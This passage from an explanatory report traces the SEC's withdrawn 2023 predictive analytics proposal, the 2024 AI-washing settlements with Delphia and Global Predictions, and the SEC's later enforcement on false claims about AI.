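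Andrew Vollmer, a former deputy general counsel of the SEC, argued that these provisions were subordinate to the sections around them and did not give the agency a separate power to regulate technology. Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards replied that the text did grant a separate power, and that the heading Congress placed it under, "Other matters", could not override the plain words. They also warned that a court might not adopt the best reading of the statute, and expected the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to be particularly hostile.

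The Investment Company Institute also said the rules would violate the First Amendment because a firm using covered technology could not send even educational material until it had checked for conflicts and dealt with any that put the firm's interest first.

### What the letters asked for

The SEC received nearly 100 written submissions by the deadline, mostly from institutions and companies that strongly opposed the proposal, according to a Markets Media post by the trade association SIFMA and the law firm Debevoise. The Investment Company Institute asked the SEC to withdraw the rules, hold roundtables, identify specific problems and only then design a proportionate solution. The Investment Adviser Association also requested withdrawal (*IAA Opposes SEC Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, 2023), and the US Chamber of Commerce told the SEC to abandon a plan it called "entirely unworkable."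 PLANADVISER's *Does Anyone Support the Predictive Analytics Rule?* (2023) found "letter after letter" calling for full withdrawal.

The SEC's comment file also lists letters from Schwab, Fidelity, Vanguard, Morgan Stanley, Robinhood and other large firms. It records dozens of meetings with industry representatives over the following year, and fewer with consumer groups and academics.

Law professors Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy, in paid work for the International Institute of Law and Finance (2024), preferred guidance to a rule. If the SEC insisted on a rule, they wanted it to issue a new proposal first.

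The proposal had fewer supporters than opponents, and several supporters wanted changes. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the rules "essential to protect investors" (Powell, 2024, *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC’s predictive analytics proposal*).

### The SEC's own advisers and Congress

Concerns about the proposal arose even in the Investor Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the SEC on investors' interests. A draft recommendation that the committee discussed in December 2023 warned that the proposal's main definitions might go too far and limit investors' choices (Nelson, 2023). Commissioner Jaime Lizárraga, who supported the proposal, said the draft gave too little weight to the retail investor's perspective, according to FindKnowDo's *Commissioner Lizárraga Criticizes IAC Draft Recommendations on Digital Engagement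 Practices*.

On 7 March 2024, the committee recommended that the SEC focus "covered technology" on the distinctive risks of predictive analytics and AI, and limit "investor interaction" to technologies that interact with investors or help someone interact with them. It also wanted the SEC to keep the existing definition of a conflict and have firms mitigate or eliminate conflicts only when disclosure was inadequate. It asked the SEC to clarify what counts as a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest. That clarification might have dealt with some of the prompts that worried Gensler.

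Powell reports that two members dissented. Cristina Martin Firvida, the SEC's Investor Advocate, argued that if the rules covered only exceptionally complex and opaque technology, disclosure alone should not be enough. Her approach would address the complaint about spreadsheets while keeping the ban on relying on disclosure where the argument for the ban is strongest. Leslie Van Buskirk, a Wisconsin securities regulator, feared the recommendation would remove the proposal's main benefit, which was to make firms address conflicts as early as possible.

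Twenty-one Republicans in Congress wrote to the SEC in September 2023 to question the basis for the rules and the agency's authority. Later letters in the comment file came from both parties, including one in February 2024 from 20 House members, four of them Democrats. In April 2024, the Democratic representatives Brad Sherman and Bill Foster were more supportive. They asked the SEC to explain how firms should neutralize conflicts and how the rules would apply when a technology benefited both the firm and the investor, according to MLex's *US representatives applaud SEC predictive data analytics proposal, suggest clarifications* (2024).

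### The revision that never came

By spring 2024 Gensler was preparing to revise the proposal. At a conference in March, the head of the Investment Adviser Association told him that "99.9%" of the members she had asked named the proposal as their greatest concern about the SEC, according to PLANADVISER's *Gensler Defends Predictive Analytics to Skeptical Audience* (2024). In his 16 May speech *Jack Bogle, Haystacks, and Putting the Interest of the Clients First* (2024), Gensler said he had asked staff to consider seeking comment on a modified version. A week later he told the Investment Company Institute's annual meeting that the substance of the letters, not their number, had persuaded him. Mulholland notes that he defended the proposal's core purpose on both occasions and would not promise a new version, since he had only one of the five votes.

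A new round of comments would also have addressed one of Uyeda's complaints. In his dissent, he had accused the SEC of proposing "somewhat outlandish" rules and then adopting different ones whose details the public had never seen.

The legal context changed on 5 June 2024, when the Fifth Circuit struck down a separate set of SEC rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds. The SEC had based those rules partly on section 211(h). In *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, the court read that provision together with the rest of the Dodd-Frank section that created it, and concluded that the provision protected retail customers and had nothing to do with private funds.

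The predictive analytics rule for advisers also covered investors in private funds, so its coverage of them would probably have failed in the same court. The ruling did not decide whether the SEC could regulate prompts to retail customers. But the judges had interpreted section 211(h) in light of the provisions around it, as Vollmer had urged, and that made the rest of the proposal riskier to defend. On 9 July the six associations that had won the case wrote to the SEC about the proposal.

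The SEC's spring 2024 agenda set a non-binding target of October 2024 for a revised proposal, according to PLANADVISER's *Swing Pricing, Predictive Analytics, Safeguarding SEC Proposals to be Re-Proposed* (2024). IPA's *The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Looks Ahead to 2025* (2024) reports that the date then slipped to 2025, although Gensler still considered the rule a priority. Securities Law Blog's *SEC’s Fall 2024 Flex Regulatory Agenda* (2025) notes that the fall agenda again listed the rule at the proposal stage, after it had been listed for final adoption for some time.

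Gensler left office on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and Uyeda became acting chair. An executive order that month paused pending federal rules for review, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* (2025).

On 27 March the SEC held a roundtable on AI in finance. Caroline Crenshaw, a Democratic commissioner, took credit for the idea of the roundtable in her opening remarks. Crenshaw (2025) recalled that her main question about the 2023 proposal had been about its scope. Peirce, in *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence* (2025), said the SEC had fallen for sensationalism when it tried to regulate "broadly and clumsily". She did not rule out future action, but she wanted the agency to understand a particular problem with AI before deciding that the problem needed a rule.

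### Withdrawal

The SEC, under its new chair, Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others on subjects including cybersecurity, the custody of clients' assets and environmental disclosures by funds. It said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas.

A proposed rule is not binding, so the withdrawal did not change any firm's duties. But the SEC would now have to issue a new proposal and take public comments again before adopting such a rule. The law firm Proskauer (2025) explains that under the previous administration, the SEC had sometimes reopened comments on an old proposal and then gone straight to a final rule, leaving the public to guess which version it now favoured.

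SEC representatives had said that the AI roundtable and others on related topics would help inform future AI proposals, according to the legal blog freewritings.law. Proskauer thought the rapid adoption of AI might eventually lead the SEC to act, probably with a materially different scope and compliance burden.

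## What did Delphia and Global Predictions do wrong, and what cases followed?

While the industry fought the 2023 proposal, the SEC used older law against a simpler problem, AI washing. On 18 March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Neither case depended on the proposal, so withdrawing the proposal in 2025 did not affect the law behind them.

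### What counts as AI washing

Gensler had explained AI washing five weeks earlier in a speech at Yale. He said it reminded him of *The Music Man*, in which a travelling salesman cons a town into buying musical instruments. A broker or adviser could mislead the public by claiming to use an AI model when it didn't, or by misdescribing how it used AI. Companies raising money from the public also had to tell the truth about their AI.

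Gensler thought a company that talked about AI should have a reasonable basis for its claims and tell investors what that basis was. It might also need to say what it meant by AI, where it used the technology, and whether it had built or bought it. He suggested that a company that discussed AI on earnings calls or at length with its board should ask whether AI was "material", meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision.

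The main statute for advisers is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 206(1) covers deliberate or reckless fraud on clients. Section 206(2) requires only negligence, so the SEC can win without proving that an adviser meant to deceive anyone. In one case, the SEC accused the adviser Jeffrey Cutter and his firm of recommending insurance products without adequately disclosing the large commissions they earned. At trial in April 2025, the jury rejected the claim under section 206(1) but found them liable under section 206(2) (SEC, 2026).

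The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under section 206(2) and two rules for advisers. The Marketing Rule prohibits a registered adviser from publishing an advertisement that contains an untrue statement of material fact, or a material claim that the adviser has no reasonable basis to think it could substantiate if the SEC asked. The Compliance Rule requires written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations.

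### The claims and the findings

Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) gives a detailed account of both SEC orders. Their main findings about AI were:

| Claim | What the SEC found |
|---|---|
| Delphia used machine learning to analyse "the collective data shared by its members" and choose investments | It collected some client data but never used them in its investing algorithms |
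| Delphia would pool each new client's data with everyone else's "to power our algorithm" | It had no algorithm that could use client data |
| Global Predictions was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not produce documents to support the claim |
| Global Predictions' technology incorporated "expert AI driven forecasts" | It did not |

### Delphia's two extra years

Delphia, a robo-adviser based in Toronto, invited customers to contribute their data as well as their money. According to JD Supra's *SEC Marketing Rule*, the firm planned to collect information from sources such as social media, bank accounts and credit-card transactions and feed it into its algorithms. From August 2019, Delphia claimed in a press release, on its website and in its brochure that it was already doing so. The brochure, which describes the firm's business to clients, is part of Form ADV, which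 advisers file with the SEC. For almost three years, Delphia also promised on its website AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big".

SEC examiners found these statements while examining the firm. When they asked about them in July 2021, Delphia admitted that it had not used any client data and had no algorithm for doing so. It corrected its brochure the next month but did not mention the correction in the section that summarizes material changes. In October it told the examiners that it would review its other documents and fix any false statements about client data. It also created a compliance manager position and hired two outside consultants.

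But Delphia kept making the claim for another two years. In emails in 2021 and 2022, it told new clients that their data were helping to train its algorithm. In a November 2022 press release, it described algorithms that combined members' data with commercial data to make predictions about thousands of companies. Meanwhile, the firm told certain investors that it did not yet have enough client data to be useful.

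The SEC attributed this to poor controls. Delphia had no social media policy, and several employees and consultants reviewed its advertising without a clear division of responsibility. That may explain how an old claim survived in a new email, but it is a weaker excuse because Delphia had already admitted to the SEC that the claim was untrue. Mayer Brown thought Delphia's broken promises to examiners had probably increased the SEC's interest in the case.

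Delphia ran a real business. JD Supra notes that it traded for more than 29,000 retail accounts and used algorithms to manage portfolios according to clients' goals and risk tolerance. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing* adds that Delphia may have intended to use AI to inform its algorithm. Delphia's false claim was about the feature that was supposed to set it apart from other robo-advisers, and customers who believed it had a reason to hand over private information that did nothing to improve their returns.

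### Global Predictions and the "first AI advisor"

Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, runs PortfolioPilot, an online platform that recommends how clients should divide up their investments. It registered with the SEC on 14 August 2023 and began advertising its AI that day. Fox Business reported in *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC* that the SEC had "approved" the ChatGPT-driven platform as a registered adviser. But the registered adviser was the company, not the platform, and PortfolioPilot's website now explains that registration "does not imply a certain level of skill or training", on a page updated in May 2026.

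Global Predictions' platform did have a chatbot, but it only passed on recommendations that other algorithms had produced. According to Davis Polk's summary, the SEC alleged that the company did not use AI to make its recommendations. The case illustrates why Gensler wanted firms to define AI. A customer who gets investment advice while chatting with a language model could easily assume that the model worked out the advice.

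Much of the case had nothing to do with AI. The SEC also found that Global Predictions had:

- advertised tax-loss harvesting, the practice of selling investments at a loss to reduce a tax bill, as a service that could save users "thousands of dollars", when it offered no such service
- claimed to have more than $6 billion of assets on its platform, although it reported no assets under management to the SEC
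- published hypothetical investment performance on its public website, where anyone could see it, without the appropriate disclosures
- published testimonials from two people who had outside business relationships with its chief executive and a third who was a close relative of his, without disclosing these conflicts
- put a clause in its contract that purported to free it from liability for "any claim or demand"
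- reserved the right to change the contract without advance notice, and told clients to keep checking its website for changes

The same contract said that the firm did not give financial or investment advice, which is hard to reconcile with calling itself a financial advisor. Even without its claims about AI, Global Predictions would have had a serious problem with the Marketing Rule.

### The penalties

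Delphia agreed to pay a penalty of $225,000, less than $8 for each retail account it had traded for, and Global Predictions agreed to pay $175,000. Both firms accepted a censure and an order to stop violating the law, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2024). The SEC credited both with cooperating.

Gensler said in the announcement that AI washing "hurts investors", but the SEC did not estimate how much the clients of either firm had lost. His enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, also warned public companies about similar misstatements.

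Mayer Brown compared the cases to earlier ones about "green-washing", in which advisers exaggerated their attention to environmental and social issues, and saw no attempt by the SEC to make new rules through enforcement. This seems right, since the SEC did not need a theory of AI to show that Delphia had described an algorithm it didn't have. The cases also provide little evidence about the danger that led Gensler to propose new rules. He feared AI that could predict customers' behavior well enough to exploit them, while Delphia's customers were paying for predictions that didn't use the firm's data about them.

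### Were these the first cases?

Law firms disagreed about how new the settlements were. Latham & Watkins called them the "first ever" enforcement actions for AI washing. Mayer Brown more narrowly called them the SEC's first "explicit" AI-related actions against investment advisers. A WilmerHale alert, reprinted by Mondaq as *SEC Brings Two More AI Washing Enforcement Actions Against Investment Advisers*, treated them as a continuation of earlier work.

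The broadest version of the claim is wrong. The SEC announced *SEC v. Tadrus*, its case against Mina Tadrus and the firm Tadrus Capital, on 2 August 2023, a week after it voted on the predictive analytics proposal. Gensler cited the case in his Yale speech, a month before the settlements, to support his point that a company raising money from the public must be truthful about its use of AI. If AI washing means any false claim about AI made to investors, the SEC was pursuing it before the Delphia case. Mayer Brown's version may still hold, depending on what counts as "explicit".

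### Exaggeration and bait

Delphia and Global Predictions were operating businesses that overstated what their technology did. In other cases, fraudsters used AI to attract investors to schemes that could have used any fashionable technology. Grewal described one early SEC case as "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords", according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Quiet AI Revolution*. In January 2024, the SEC joined state regulators and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, in warning the public about investment fraud involving AI.

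The remedies differ too. An operating firm can take down the false advertisement and stay in business, as Global Predictions did. It is still registered with the SEC, and it says on its website that more than 50,000 people use PortfolioPilot to analyse portfolios worth over $40 billion. When a scheme mentions AI only to attract investors, correcting the claim leaves them with nothing of value, and their main concern is whether anyone can recover their money.

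In April 2025, the SEC charged the founder and former chief executive of Nate, a start-up it described as an AI company, with fraudulently raising more than $42 million by selling company stock. It alleged that he had made false and misleading statements about how the company used AI. The alleged victims were investors in the company, whereas Delphia and Global Predictions had misled clients and prospective clients of an advisory service. The sum was also far larger than any in the 2024 settlements, and the SEC charged the founder personally.

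### Enforcement after Gensler

The Nate case came three months after Gensler left office, and it fits the new leadership's stated priorities. In its results for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, the SEC said it had refocused on fraud and on holding individuals responsible. Almost nine in ten of the standalone cases it filed under Uyeda and Atkins charged at least one person. The SEC listed the Nate case among those involving emerging technologies and mentioned its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, launched in February 2025 to combat misconduct in areas including AI, blockchain and cybersecurity. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* took this as a renewed commitment to tackle AI washing.

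The new leadership was openly hostile to much of its predecessors' work. In the results, it criticized 95 earlier actions over firms' failure to keep records of employees' messages, along with several cases about crypto registration and the definition of a dealer, because they identified no direct harm to investors. It did not list the AI-washing cases among the mistakes. This is consistent with Uyeda's argument in 2023, when he opposed the proposal partly because he thought existing law was enough.

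The SEC can also police claims about AI without enforcement. Donahue (2026) describes 2025 as a transition year in which the SEC's staff questioned companies about AI passages in their filings and the agency made AI a focus of its 2026 examinations. A company that receives such a question can correct its wording before anyone brings a case, an opportunity similar to the one Delphia had in 2021.

In a speech on AI in early 2026, Atkins said that "misconduct remains misconduct" and that bad actors had begun to exploit AI and the buzz about it, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. Gensler had also warned about false claims that exploit the "buzz" around a new technology. The two chairs sounded much alike on AI washing, though they disagreed about whether AI called for a new rule.

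In the speech, Atkins also discussed the SEC's own use of AI. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI Strategy Governance and the Discipline of Principles* (2026) reports that a task force created in August 2025 was helping to develop tools to detect possible fraud and review companies' disclosures faster. Atkins said the SEC could not bring an enforcement action only because an algorithm had flagged something as suspicious.

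The SEC's overall caseload was shrinking. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares three fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Civil penalties | Returned to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $2.1 billion | $345 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $1.3 billion* | $262 million |
| 2026 | 348 | $343 million | $731 million |

*This is the SEC's adjusted figure, which leaves out the judgments in an old $8 billion Ponzi case and amounts the agency treated as paid through other proceedings. The unadjusted figure is $7.2 billion.

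These totals cover every kind of securities case, so they cannot show whether the SEC was pursuing AI washing more or less often. The SEC (2026) announced the 2026 figures on 10 November and quoted Atkins as saying that the number of actions was not the most telling measure of its work. The year's priorities included fraud and violations that compromise companies' disclosures, both of which can cover false claims about AI. WilmerHale notes that the docket included two sweeps over misleading Forms ADV, the form that contained Delphia's brochure. The firm expects a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, named after the federal government's current term for AI, to help the SEC spot anomalies earlier and demand documents more often.

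By then the SEC was also looking at companies whose AI was real. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, said on 30 October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. In *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, Prentice (2026) reported for Reuters that investors feared a bubble inflated by circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance and buy from one another. Big technology stocks had fallen that week after companies disclosed how much cash they were spending on AI. Woodcock said he mainly wanted investors to know "what they're getting into", and that if companies failed to disclose accurately, "enforcement will be present".

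A company could satisfy every test in the Delphia case, with models that work exactly as advertised, and still mislead investors in its filings about who was paying for the models or how long the money would last. Woodcock did not name any company or announce a case.

He also told Reuters that AI had made scams easier and cheaper to produce at scale, and that brokers needed procedures to protect retail investors from them. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his staff were looking for fraudsters who use AI to dupe people on social media and for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

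Responsibility may be harder to prove when the deception comes from an AI system. At Yale, Gensler had divided such cases into three groups, drawing on a paper by Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein. Someone who programs an algorithm to defraud the public has committed fraud. If the harm was foreseeable, responsibility depends on whether the person who deployed the model acted reasonably, for example by testing it and limiting what it could do. Gensler left truly unpredictable harm partly to the courts, though he thought most opportunities for deception fell into the first two groups. A 2023 Senate bill would have gone further and made people who deploy an AI model liable for whatever it did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.
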